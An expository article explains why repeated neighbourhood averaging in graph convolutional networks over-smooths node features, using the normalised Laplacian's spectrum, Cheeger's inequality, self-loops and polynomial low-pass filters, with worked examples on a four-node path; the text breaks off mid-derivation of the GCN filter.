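# Why repeated neighbourhood averaging over-smooths: the graph Laplacian's spectrum and low-pass filtering

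## Graphs, node features and neighbourhood averaging

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data about things and the connections between them, such as atoms and their bonds or papers and their citations. Each thing is a node of a graph, each connection is an edge, and each node has a list of numbers that describes it. A layer of the network computes a new list for each node by averaging the node's list with its neighbours' lists and then transforming the result. Researchers use these models to predict molecular properties, sort documents by subject and forecast road traffic.

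Averaging helps when neighbours resemble one another, but a deep network averages many times. The nodes' features can then become so similar that they lose the input information that distinguished the nodes. Researchers call this over-smoothing. Much of the theory rests on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph's connections. Its eigenvectors split the node features into parts that fade at different speeds under repeated averaging.

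### Graphs as matrices

Most of the theory concerns undirected graphs, in which every edge runs both ways. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of its neighbours. Roth (2025) explains in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* that theorists usually work with matrices instead of the graph. For a graph of n nodes, the adjacency matrix A is n × n, with a 1 wherever the row's node and the column's node are neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. The degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature.

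Cora, a citation network used in most papers on this subject, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record whether particular words occur in it, so X is a 2,708 × 1,433 matrix. The papers fall into seven subject classes, and the usual task is to predict the class of every paper from the labels of a few.

Each column of X is a graph signal, which assigns one number to each node. Cora has 1,433 of these signals. Neighbourhood averaging works on each column separately, so any result about averaging a single signal applies to every column of X.

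A very small graph is enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Take four nodes in a row, with an edge between each node and the next. The end nodes have degree 1 and the middle nodes degree 2, so the degrees are 1, 2, 2, 1 and the adjacency matrix is

```
A =  0  1  0  0
     1  0  1  0
     0  1  0  1
     0  0  1  0
```

Let the signal on this path be (4, 0, 0, 0): node 1 has the value 4 and the others have nothing.

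### One layer of a graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network, or GCN, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. H denotes the features at some layer, with H = X at the start. In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) break the layer into averaging, a linear transformation and a nonlinearity.

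For the averaging, the layer multiplies H by the matrix

S̃ = (D + I)^(−1/2) (A + I) (D + I)^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. Adding I to A gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that a node's own value counts in its average. Node by node, if d_i is the degree of node i, its new value is

x_i / (d_i + 1) + the sum over neighbours j of x_j / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)).

On the path, the degrees plus one are 2, 3, 3, 2. Node 1 keeps 4/2 = 2. Node 2 had 0 of its own and takes 4/√(2·3) ≈ 1.63 from node 1. Node 3 is next to nodes 2 and 4, both of which held 0, so it stays at 0, and so does node 4. One averaging step thus turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 1.63, 0, 0). The full matrix, to three decimals, is

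```
S̃ =  0.500  0.408  0      0
     0.408  0.333  0.333  0
     0      0.333  0.333  0.408
     0      0      0.408  0.500
```

"Averaging" is a slightly loose word for this, because the weights in a row of S̃ need not add up to one. They add up to 0.91 for node 1 and 1.07 for node 2. An ordinary mean over node 2 and its neighbours would be 4/3 ≈ 1.33, less than the 1.63 above. The square roots are there to make the matrix symmetric, which makes its eigenvectors easy to work with.

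The linear transformation multiplies the averaged features on the right by a learned weight matrix W. This mixes the columns but not the rows, so it combines each node's own features and passes no information along the edges. In the two-layer GCN that Kipf and Welling trained on Cora, the first weight matrix turns 1,433 features into 16 and the second turns those 16 into seven scores, one per class.

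The nonlinearity acts on each number by itself. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Put together, a layer computes

H_next = ReLU(S̃ H W),

except that the last layer has a softmax in place of ReLU, a function that converts a node's scores into class probabilities.

The GCN is an example of a message passing model. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) gave this template its name in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, a paper on predicting the properties of small molecules, and fitted at least eight existing types of model into it. For every neighbour of a node, a message function computes a vector from the features of the two nodes and of the edge between them. The model adds up these vectors, and an update function combines the total with the node's current features. In a GCN, each node counts as its own neighbour,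 the message is the neighbour's feature vector times the matching entry of S̃, and the update multiplies the total by W and applies ReLU.

Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, catalogue more than 200 later architectures that fill in this template, separating the operator that determines where information moves from the map that determines what moves. In a GCN, the operator is S̃ and what moves is HW. A matrix in the position of S̃ is called a propagation matrix. Over-smoothing starts with this matrix, since it is the only part of the layer that combines different nodes' features.

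How much do the other parts matter? Wu and colleagues suspected that most of the GCN's benefit came from the averaging, so they deleted the nonlinearities between layers. What is left is linear. The weight matrices of the K layers multiply out into one matrix Θ, the K averaging steps become the power S̃^K, and the model's prediction is

softmax(S̃^K X Θ).

This model is called simple graph convolution (SGC). S̃^K X has no learnable parameters, so it can be computed once before training, and training reduces to logistic regression on the smoothed features. SGC performed about as well as the GCN on citation and social-network benchmarks. It is also easier to analyse theoretically, because its averaging is only a fixed filter on the signals in X.

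More layers are useful because they let a node use information from farther away. One averaging step moves information along one edge, so a node in a K-layer network draws only on nodes at most K edges away. On the path, node 1's value first reaches node 4 at the third step, so a two-layer model cannot use it to compute node 4's output.

### The first reports of over-smoothing

Kipf and Welling tested the effect of depth in an appendix, training GCNs with up to ten layers on Cora and two other citation networks, Citeseer and Pubmed. They used all the labels and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set. Two or three layers gave the best accuracy. Past seven layers, training could become difficult without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They attributed this difficulty to the growing neighbourhood behind each prediction.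 They also mentioned the risk of overfitting, since a deeper network has more parameters that can fit noise in the training data, but they did not mention smoothing.

Some later papers have reported this result slightly inaccurately. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, place the peak at around seven or eight layers, but the original appendix gives that as the depth where training starts to become difficult. Roth says Kipf and Welling argued against overfitting as the main cause, although they had listed it as a possible problem. Roth's own repetition of the experiment on Cora is better evidence against overfitting, because training and test accuracy both fell with depth, whereas an overfitted network normally does well on its training data.

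The name came from Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their starting question was why GCNs work at all. They compared the GCN with a fully connected network, which is the same model without S̃, on Cora with 20 labelled papers per class:

| Layers | Fully connected network | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 55.9% | 79.8% |

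The only difference between the columns is the averaging, so the gain must come from there. Li and colleagues recognised the operation as a form of Laplacian smoothing, a technique with roots in computer graphics, where it evens out bumpy surfaces. Laplacian smoothing replaces a node's value x_i with

(1 − γ) x_i + γ × (the mean over the node and its neighbours),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves. With γ = 1 the node simply takes the mean, and if one then swaps the weights of the mean for the symmetric weights of S̃, the result is exactly the GCN's averaging step. Nodes in the same cluster tend to have many edges between them, so smoothing draws their features together and makes the classes easier to separate.

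By the same reasoning, too much smoothing may also mix the features of nodes from different clusters, and then no classifier can tell them apart. Li and colleagues illustrated this with Zachary's karate club, a social network with 34 members in two factions and 78 edges. They passed it through untrained GCNs of one to five layers with random weights and plotted each member as a point in the plane. The factions were not well separated after one layer, were fairly distinct after two, and mixed together from three layers on. They also proved a theorem about the limit of infinitely many averaging steps without weights or nonlinearities.

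Li and colleagues' plot shows only one small network, Zachary's karate club. Kipf and Welling had put the same network through an untrained three-layer GCN and obtained an arrangement they thought comparable to that of DeepWalk, a method that does train its node representations. They used a different nonlinearity (tanh), four hidden features where Li and colleagues had 16, and four communities as labels. The depth at which the communities become indistinguishable depends on such choices, and neither plot involves a trained classifier. When Li and colleagues did train deeper GCNs, they reported that accuracy dropped drastically and wrote that this was "probably due to overfitting". They named over-smoothing in that paper but did not attribute the loss of accuracy in their own experiments to it.

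Li and colleagues also considered shallow networks inadequate. With only 0.5% of Cora labelled, a two-layer GCN trained without a validation set reached 42.6% accuracy, against 56.4% for label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores the features. With 5% labelled, the GCN did better, at 79.3% against 70.2%. When labels are scarce, two layers do not carry the label information far enough, but adding layers causes over-smoothing.

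Within a few years, over-smoothing had become the standard explanation for why deep graph networks perform badly. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) lists thirty works that name it as the cause, starting with Li and colleagues, and treats the claim as a common belief that needs checking. The drop in accuracy is easy to reproduce. Kormann and colleagues measured 77.1% for a two-layer GCN on Cora, 74.3% for four layers, 36.0% for eight and 31.9% for sixteen. Accuracy stays at 31.9% for 32 and 64 layers, as it would if the network were assigning every paper to the same class. Kormann and colleagues still doubt that over-smoothing is the main cause. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, go further and blame vanishing gradients, in which the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. They attribute this to the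 weights and nonlinearities, not to the averaging.

### Eigenvectors and what averaging leaves behind

To settle that dispute, it helps to know what the averaging does on its own, and eigenvectors are the right tool for this. An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, so multiplying it by the matrix gives the same vector times a number, called the eigenvalue.

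The simplest example is a graph with two nodes and one edge. With self-loops, both nodes have degree 2, and every entry of S̃ is 1/2. Multiplying S̃ by the signal (1, 1) gives (1, 1) back, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so that is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Any signal on the two nodes is a combination of these. For instance, (4, 0) is 2 × (1, 1) plus 2 × (1, −1). Averaging keeps the first part and removes the second, which holds the difference between the nodes, so the result is (2, 2).

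The same decomposition works on any undirected graph, because every signal can be written as a sum of eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. Each averaging step multiplies each piece by its eigenvalue, so K steps multiply it by that eigenvalue to the power K. On larger graphs, pieces rarely disappear in one step as (1, −1) did. Some shrink slowly, at a rate that depends on the graph. On the four-node path, one step leaves (2, 1.63, 0, 0), which still shows which end the 4 came from. Which parts of the input features are left after many steps?

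## The normalised Laplacian and the range of its eigenvalues

The answer depends on the eigenvalues of S̃, which are easiest to find through the Laplacian. S̃ equals I − L̃, where L̃ is the normalised Laplacian of the graph with self-loops. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue λ̃ of L̃ corresponds to an eigenvalue 1 − λ̃ of S̃. A signal that averaging leaves unchanged has Laplacian eigenvalue 0, and a signal that one step erases, like (1, −1) on the two-node graph, has Laplacian eigenvalue 1. The theory is simplest without self-loops, and adding them afterwards takes only a small change.

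### Three Laplacians

The name comes from calculus, where the Laplace operator compares a function's value at a point with its average nearby. Three matrices make a similar comparison on a graph. The unnormalised Laplacian is D − A. Multiplying a signal f by it gives node i the value

the sum over neighbours j of (f_i − f_j).

A node with a hundred neighbours has a hundred terms in this sum, so it tends to get a large value whether or not it differs much from any one of them. The random-walk Laplacian corrects for this by dividing each row by the degree:

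L_rw = D^(−1)(D − A) = I − D^(−1)A.

The random-walk Laplacian, I − D^(−1)A, replaces f_i with f_i minus the plain mean of f over node i's neighbours. It gets its name from D^(−1)A, which holds the transition probabilities for a walker who moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at every step.

L_rw is not symmetric. On the four-node path, its entry for nodes 1 and 2 is −1 in row 1 and −1/2 in row 2, because node 1 has one neighbour and node 2 has two. The symmetric normalised Laplacian shares the division equally between rows and columns:

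L = D^(−1/2)(D − A)D^(−1/2) = I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2).

On the path this is

```
L =  1      −0.707   0       0
    −0.707   1      −0.5     0
     0      −0.5     1      −0.707
     0       0      −0.707   1
```

The three formulas stand side by side in *Notes on Elementary Spectral Graph Theory* (2013), where the two normalised matrices have the names L_sym and L_rw. "The normalised Laplacian" usually means the symmetric one, though some mathematicians use the phrase for L_rw. The difference hardly matters for eigenvalues, because the two matrices have the same ones. Suppose that Lx = λx, and divide each node's value by the square root of its degree to get f = D^(−1/2)x. Since L_rw = D^(−1/2) L D^(1/2),

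L_rw f = D^(−1/2) L x = λf.

A vector x is an eigenvector of L exactly when f = D^(−1/2)x is an eigenvector of L_rw with the same eigenvalue. Most proofs about L are easier to follow when written in terms of f.

The symmetric version is still better for calculation, because its eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to one another. It also helps with repeated steps. Wildstrom (2003), in *Introducing Spectral Graph Theory*, rewrites powers of the random-walk matrix, (D^(−1)A)^k, as D^(−1/2)(D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2))^k D^(1/2), where the middle matrix is symmetric.

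No such rescaling turns L into the unnormalised Laplacian, D − A. On the path, L and L_rw both have the eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, while D − A has 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The three matrices agree up to a constant factor only when every node has the same degree d, in which case D − A = dL.

### The quadratic form as a sum over edges

What does the size of an eigenvalue tell us about its eigenvector? Multiply L by a signal on both sides to get the number xᵀLx, which mathematicians call the quadratic form of L. From the definition,

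xᵀLx = (the sum of x_i² over nodes) − 2 × (the sum of x_i x_j / √(d_i d_j) over edges).

Node i belongs to d_i edges, so x_i² can be cut into d_i equal shares of x_i²/d_i, one for each of them. An edge between i and j then collects x_i²/d_i from one end, x_j²/d_j from the other, and the cross term −2x_i x_j/√(d_i d_j). Those three terms form a perfect square, so

xᵀLx = the sum over edges of (x_i/√d_i − x_j/√d_j)².

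In terms of f, the right-hand side is just the sum of (f_i − f_j)² over edges. This sum of squared differences is the Dirichlet energy of the signal, and for a whole feature matrix the energies of the columns add up to the trace of XᵀLX. (Other versions of the energy use a different Laplacian.)

If x is an eigenvector, xᵀLx = λxᵀx. Dividing by xᵀx, which equals the sum of d_i f_i², gives

λ = (the sum over edges of (f_i − f_j)²) / (the sum over nodes of d_i f_i²).

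An eigenvalue is therefore the amount by which its eigenvector changes across edges, relative to the eigenvector's overall size. A small eigenvalue means that linked nodes have nearly equal values of f, which is what "smooth" means on a graph. The path has four eigenvectors, and the formula can be checked on each:

| λ | f on nodes 1 to 4 | Squared differences across the three edges | Their sum | Sum of d_i f_i² |
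|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) | 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | (1, −0.5, −0.5, 1) | 2.25, 0, 2.25 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 6 |

The signals in the table, from top to bottom, change sign 0, 1, 2 and 3 times along the path. This is why the eigenvalues are called frequencies, by analogy with waves.

The smoothness is in f, not x. The eigenvector of L for the eigenvalue 0 is x = (1, 1.414, 1.414, 1), whose entries vary with node degree.

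The formula also works for signals that are not eigenvectors, where the ratio xᵀLx / xᵀx is a weighted mean of the eigenvalues. For x = (4, 0, 0, 0) on the path, only the first edge has a difference, so xᵀLx = 16. Since xᵀx is also 16, the ratio is 1. This spike on a single node is far from smooth, and it has parts at every frequency. Written in the eigenvectors of L, it has 1/6 of its squared length at eigenvalue 0, 1/3 at 0.5, 1/3 at 1.5 and 1/6 at 2. The mean of the eigenvalues with those weights is also 1.

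### Why no eigenvalue is below 0 or above 2

A standard lemma in the first chapter of Chung's *Spectral Graph Theory* (1997), *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph*, gives the range of the eigenvalues and explains what it means for one to lie at either end. The proof uses only the ratio for λ above. We assume for now that every node has at least one neighbour.

The lower end is immediate. The numerator is a sum of squares and the denominator is positive, so λ ≥ 0.

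λ is 0 exactly when every term (f_i − f_j)² is 0, which means that f takes the same value at both ends of every edge. So f is constant on each connected component, which is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along edges, with no edge leaving the set. Each component can have its own constant, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs exactly as many times as there are components. Since x = D^(1/2)f, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0 in a connected graph is D^(1/2)·1, where 1 is the signal with the value 1 everywhere, so its value at node i is √d_i. A graph with several components has one such vector for each, with zeros on all the other components.

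For the upper end, take any two numbers a and b. Since 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² = (a + b)², which is never negative,

(a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²),

with equality only when a = −b. Apply this to every edge and add up. On the left is the numerator of λ. On the right, each f_i² appears once for every edge at node i, so d_i times, and the total is twice the denominator. Hence λ ≤ 2.

An eigenvalue of exactly 2 requires equality on every edge, so f_j = −f_i whenever i and j are neighbours. The size of f is then constant within each component, and since f is not zero everywhere, it is non-zero throughout at least one component. Every edge in that component joins a node with positive f to a node with negative f, so the component is bipartite, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups with no edge inside either group. Conversely, if a component is bipartite and has at least one edge, let f be 1 on one group,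 −1 on the other, and 0 on all other components. Every neighbour of a node in that component has the opposite value, so (L_rw f)_i = f_i − (−f_i) = 2f_i, and 2 is an eigenvalue.

The four-node path has 2 as an eigenvalue because it is bipartite, with nodes 1 and 3 in one group and nodes 2 and 4 in the other. A triangle is not bipartite, because any split into two groups leaves an edge inside one of them, and its eigenvalues are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The spectrum (set of eigenvalues) of a bipartite graph is also symmetric about 1, because flipping the sign of an eigenvector f for λ on one of the groups gives an eigenvector for 2 − λ. On the path, this pairs 0 with 2 and 0.5 with 1.5.

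The formula for L would divide by zero at nodes without neighbours, so Chung sets their rows of L to zero. Each such node is a component by itself and adds an eigenvalue 0, with an eigenvector that is non-zero only at that node. The condition "with at least one edge" excludes these nodes, which are trivially bipartite but do not produce an eigenvalue 2.

Without isolated nodes, the diagonal entries of L are all 1, so the n eigenvalues add up to n. One of them is 0, so the others average n/(n − 1), and the largest is always above 1. Bauer and Jost, in *Bipartite and neighborhood graphs and the spectrum of the normalized graph Laplacian*, describe the largest eigenvalue as controlling how close a connected graph is to being bipartite. A value just under 2 means that some large part of the graph nearly splits into two groups with almost all of its edges between them.

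### The smallest positive eigenvalue and bottlenecks

If 0 occurs twice as an eigenvalue, the graph is in two pieces. A graph that is almost in two pieces has a second eigenvalue just above 0, and Cheeger's inequality makes this precise.

It requires a measure of "almost in two pieces". Call the sum of the degrees in a set of nodes S its volume, vol S. For any S with at most half of the graph's total volume, let

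h(S) = (the number of edges leaving S) / vol S,

and let the Cheeger constant h be the smallest value of h(S) over all such sets. Beers, Mulas and Petr (2026), in *Cheeger-type inequalities for the second largest spectral gap from 1*, give h(S) a useful reading. Start a random walker in S, choosing the starting node with probability proportional to its degree. Then h(S) is the probability that the walker's first step leads out of S. The Cheeger constant belongs to the set that is hardest to leave. On the four-node path, that set is one half of the path, with a volume of 3 and one edge leaving it, so h = 1/3.

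For a connected graph, write λ₂ for the smallest positive eigenvalue. Cheeger's inequality, of which Chung proves both halves in *Laplacians of graphs and Cheeger inequalities*, is

h²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2h.

λ₂ is small if and only if the graph has a tight bottleneck. For the path, the inequality puts λ₂ between 0.056 and 0.667, and the true value is 0.5.

The right-hand half is easy to prove. λ₂ is the smallest value that the edge ratio can take among signals perpendicular to the eigenvector for 0, which in terms of f means signals whose degree-weighted sum is zero. Any such signal gives an upper bound. Cut the graph into the bottleneck set S and the rest, R, and let f be 1/vol S on S and −1/vol R on R. Only the edges across the cut contribute to the numerator, and the ratio works out as

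(the number of edges cut) × (1/vol S + 1/vol R).

Neither fraction in the brackets is larger than 1/vol S, since S has the smaller volume, so the whole is at most 2h.

The left-hand half is harder to prove, but the proof also gives a way to find a bottleneck. The method sorts the nodes by their value of f in the eigenvector for λ₂ and considers only the cuts that separate the nodes below some threshold from those above it. Chung's proof shows that at least one of these n − 1 cuts has a ratio of at most √(2λ₂), so a single pass through the sorted values finds a bottleneck. On the path, the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the middle threshold gives the best cut.

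To see the scale of these numbers, compare some graphs with 20 nodes, using formulas that Chung lists for the spectra of standard families:

| Graph on 20 nodes | Smallest positive eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (every pair linked) | 1.053 | 1.053 |
| Star (one centre, 19 leaves) | 1 | 2 |
| Cycle | 0.049 | 2 |
| Path | 0.014 | 2 |

Wildstrom describes this as a difference between "wide" and "narrow" graphs. A complete graph has no narrow place, while a long path has one at every edge. Dense graphs can have bottlenecks too. If a single edge joins two complete graphs of ten nodes each, each half has volume 91, so h is at most 1/91 and λ₂ is at most 0.022. This λ₂ is about fifty times smaller than that of the complete graph on the same 20 nodes, although each node still has nine or ten neighbours. The eigenvector for λ₂ is nearly constant on each half, with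 opposite signs, so this signal distinguishes the two groups.

λ₂ determines h only roughly, because its upper bound is proportional to h and its lower bound to h². The m-dimensional cube attains the upper bound, with λ₂ = 2/m and h = 1/m, while on long paths λ₂ scales as h². For a path of 100 nodes, h is 1/99, about 0.0101, and λ₂ is about 0.0005, some forty times below the upper bound of 0.0202 and ten times above the lower bound of 0.00005. If λ₂ = 0.02, there must be a set that a random walker leaves with probability at most 0.2 at the first step, but h may be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2.

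### What self-loops change

The eigenvalues that matter for a GCN are those of L̃, which has A + I in place of A and D + I in place of D. In the unnormalised Laplacian the two changes cancel, since (D + I) − (A + I) = D − A. A node never differs from itself, so its self-loop adds nothing to the sum of differences. The only effect is on the degrees that do the normalising, and the ratio for an eigenvalue becomes

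λ̃ = (the sum over edges of (f_i − f_j)²) / (the sum over nodes of (d_i + 1) f_i²).

The numerator is unchanged and the denominator is larger, which suggests that every eigenvalue goes down. This is not yet a proof, because the eigenvectors change too.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a graph without isolated nodes, the largest eigenvalue of L̃ is strictly below that of L, while the smallest stays at 0. NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, extended the result to all the eigenvalues. Their proof is shorter and avoids dealing with the changing eigenvectors by using the min-max principle, which describes eigenvalues without reference to eigenvectors. Each i-dimensional space of signals has a largest ratio that any signal in it reaches, and the i-th smallest eigenvalue is the smallest of these maxima over all such spaces.

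Adding the self-loops lowers the ratio of every signal, except those whose ratio was already 0. The maximum over each space therefore cannot rise, and neither can the smallest of these maxima, so no eigenvalue increases. The positive eigenvalues strictly decrease. In the space that gave a positive i-th eigenvalue before the change, the signal with the largest new ratio has either a ratio of 0, which is below the old eigenvalue, or a positive ratio strictly smaller than its old one, which was at most the old eigenvalue. The new i-th eigenvalue is at most this largest new ratio, so it is below the old one.

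The same argument also gives the size of the change. Since d_i + 1 = d_i(1 + 1/d_i), adding the self-loops multiplies each eigenvalue by a factor between

d_min/(d_min + 1) and d_max/(d_max + 1),

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest degrees in the graph. The upper factor already appears inside the proof by Wu and colleagues, for the largest eigenvalue, though their theorem keeps only the statement that it shrinks. If every node has degree d, all eigenvalues shrink by exactly d/(d + 1). One self-loop therefore makes a big difference in a sparse graph, halving the positive eigenvalue of a single edge from 2 to 1, and hardly any in a graph where everyone has a hundred neighbours.

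An eigenvalue of 2 is now impossible. It required f to take opposite values at the two ends of every edge, as in the bipartite case, but a node with a self-loop would then need f_i = −f_i, so f would be zero there. Isolated nodes are also no longer a special case, because each now has degree 1.

On Cora, Wu and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue falls from 2 to about 1.5. By the lemma, the eigenvalue of 2 means that Cora has at least one bipartite component, which could be just two papers linked only to each other. Such a pair cannot explain the 1.5, though, because its own largest eigenvalue drops to 1.

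NT and Maehara's theorem also shows that if the self-loops have weight γ, every positive eigenvalue keeps falling as γ grows. They warn against making γ too large, because all the eigenvalues then end up close to 0. Every signal would count as low-frequency, so the eigenvalues would no longer separate the smooth part of the features from the rest.

The four-node path is small enough to solve exactly. It looks the same from both ends, so its eigenvectors have the form (a, b, b, a) or (a, b, −b, −a), and each form leaves only a 2 × 2 problem. The first gives λ̃ = 0 and 5/6, the second 0.75 ± 0.479:

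| Without self-loops | With self-loops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.833 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.229 | 0.61 |

The degrees on the path are 1 and 2, so the ratios lie between 1/2 and 2/3. The smallest positive eigenvalue falls by the largest proportion here, so self-loops also make the smoothest non-constant signal count as even smoother.

The eigenvectors also change slightly. For the smallest positive eigenvalue, f changes from (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) to (1, 0.457, −0.457, −1), and the eigenvector for 0 changes from (1, √2, √2, 1) to (√2, √3, √3, √2). Unless all the degrees are equal, corresponding frequencies of L and L̃ therefore belong to slightly different signals, so a result about one matrix does not carry over to the other just by relabelling the eigenvalues.

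## Propagation matrices as frequency filters

Each averaging step multiplies each eigenvector component of a signal by its own factor. Engineers similarly describe an audio filter as splitting a recording into frequencies and making some of them quieter. Graph researchers borrowed this vocabulary, along with a method for working out what any propagation matrix does to the features.

### The graph Fourier transform

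Let u_1 to u_n be perpendicular eigenvectors of L, each of length 1, and let U be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The graph Fourier transform of a signal x is

x̂ = Uᵀx.

The i-th entry of x̂ = Uᵀx is u_iᵀx, the amount of u_i in x. Multiplying by U recovers the signal, x = Ux̂, so the transform loses nothing. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) introduces this transform by analogy with the ordinary Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves that are eigenfunctions of the Laplace operator. On a graph, the eigenvectors of a Laplacian replace these waves. Shuman and colleagues see no clear answer to which graph Laplacian one should use. For a GCN, L̃ is the natural choice because it has the same eigenvectors as S̃ = I − L̃.

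For the signal (4, 0, 0, 0) on the four-node path, the transform based on L̃ gives these amounts:

| Frequency λ̃ | Eigenvector of L̃ | Amount in (4, 0, 0, 0) | Amount after one averaging step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.447, 0.548, 0.548, 0.447) | 1.789 | 1.789 |
| 0.271 | (0.617, 0.346, −0.346, −0.617) | 2.468 | 1.798 |
| 0.833 | (0.548, −0.447, −0.447, 0.548) | 2.191 | 0.365 |
| 1.229 | (0.346, −0.617, 0.617, −0.346) | 1.382 | −0.316 |

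Each number in the last column is the number to its left multiplied by 1 − λ̃. Weighting the eigenvectors by these numbers and adding them up gives (2, 1.63, 0, 0), the same result as averaging the node values directly.

### Polynomial filters

A graph filter multiplies each entry of x̂ by a chosen number and then transforms back:

y = U g(Λ) Uᵀ x,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and g(Λ) has g(λ_i) in place of λ_i. The function g is the frequency response. If g is unrestricted, the filter has one free parameter for every node in the graph, and the output at a node can depend on nodes anywhere. It is also expensive. Computing U takes a number of operations proportional to n³, and applying the filter means multiplying by U twice. For Cora, U has about 7.3 million entries.

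Polynomials avoid all of this. If Lu = λu, then L²u = λLu = λ²u, and in the same way L^k u = λ^k u for every power k. A polynomial in L, such as p(L) = a_0 I + a_1 L + … + a_K L^K, therefore has the same eigenvectors as L, and

p(L)u = p(λ)u.

So p(L) is a filter with frequency response p. To apply it, one multiplies x by L repeatedly, up to K times, and sums the results with weights a_k, which requires no eigenvectors. On Cora, L has at most 13,566 non-zero entries (two for each of the 5,429 links and one for each paper), so a filter of degree 2 takes about 27,000 multiplications per signal, compared with nearly 15 million using U.

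The degree also limits how far information travels, because a polynomial of degree K in L combines values only from nodes within K hops. The entry of L for nodes i and j is zero unless they are the same node or neighbours. The corresponding entry of L² is the sum over all nodes m of L_im L_mj, and a term can be non-zero only if m is within one edge of both i and j. By the same argument, the entry of L^k is zero whenever i and j are more than k edges apart. Multiplying by S̃ once applies a polynomial of degree 1 in L̃, and SGC's S̃^K has degree K, with the response (1 − λ̃)^K.

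### From mesh smoothing to the GCN

This way of thinking appeared in computer graphics well before graph neural networks. Taubin's 1995 paper *A Signal Processing Approach To Fair Surface Design* extended discrete Fourier analysis to signals on polyhedral surfaces, which made smoothing a bumpy surface a form of low-pass filtering. If the mean at each corner point of the surface covers only its neighbours, a step of ordinary Laplacian smoothing has the response 1 − γλ. Many steps remove the noise but also shrink the shape, which eventually collapses to a single point, the mesh equivalent of over-smoothing.

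Taubin's remedy was to follow each smoothing step with a slightly larger step away from the mean. With fractions of 0.6307 and −0.6732, which later graphics work used, a pair of steps has the response

(1 − 0.6307λ)(1 + 0.6732λ).

This response equals 1 at frequency 0 and at about 0.1, and stays within about 0.1% of 1 between them. Ten such pairs leave the component at 0.1 intact and reduce the one at frequency 1 to under 1% of its size. Twenty ordinary steps with γ = 0.6307 would leave 27% of the component at 0.1. Repeated filtering can therefore preserve the low frequencies if the response stays near 1 there.

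Shuman and colleagues brought such methods together for graphs in general. One of their examples removes noise from a signal y by looking for a signal f that is close to y and also smooth, which means minimising

‖f − y‖² + γ fᵀLf.

The solution to the denoising problem is a filter with the response 1/(1 + γλ). In a test on a noisy photograph, with pixels as nodes and weaker edges between pixels of different brightness, this filter smeared the outlines much less than an ordinary blur strong enough to clean the flat areas. NT and Maehara later connected the filter to the GCN. When γ = 1 and λ is small, its response is approximately 1 − λ, which is the response of one averaging step, so one averaging step is a first-order approximation to the solution of a denoising problem.

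The step to neural networks was to learn the response from data. Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, built a network, now known as ChebNet, whose layers learn the coefficients of polynomial filters. Earlier spectral networks had learned smooth response curves, but they needed U. ChebNet writes its polynomials in terms of Chebyshev polynomials, which follow the rule

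T_0(z) = 1, T_1(z) = z, T_k(z) = 2z T_{k−1}(z) − T_{k−2}(z).

This rule is numerically stable for z between −1 and 1, so the network first rescales the Laplacian to R = 2L/λ_max − I, whose eigenvalues lie in that range. Every polynomial of degree K is a sum of Chebyshev polynomials up to T_K, so using them affects the arithmetic and the training but not which filters are possible. As a check, Defferrard and colleagues classified images of handwritten digits as graphs of pixels and reached 99.14% accuracy, against 99.33% for an ordinary image network of the same design.

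Kipf and Welling obtained the GCN by simplifying this. They kept only degree 1, so that the filter became

θ_0 x + θ_1 Rx.

They then set λ_max to 2, its upper limit, and expected training to make up for any error in scale. This makes R equal to L − I, which is −D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), and the filter becomes

θ_0 x − θ_1 D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2) x.

To save parameters they tied the two coefficients together, with θ = θ_0 = −θ_1. What remains is

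θ (I + D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2)) x = θ (2I − L) x,

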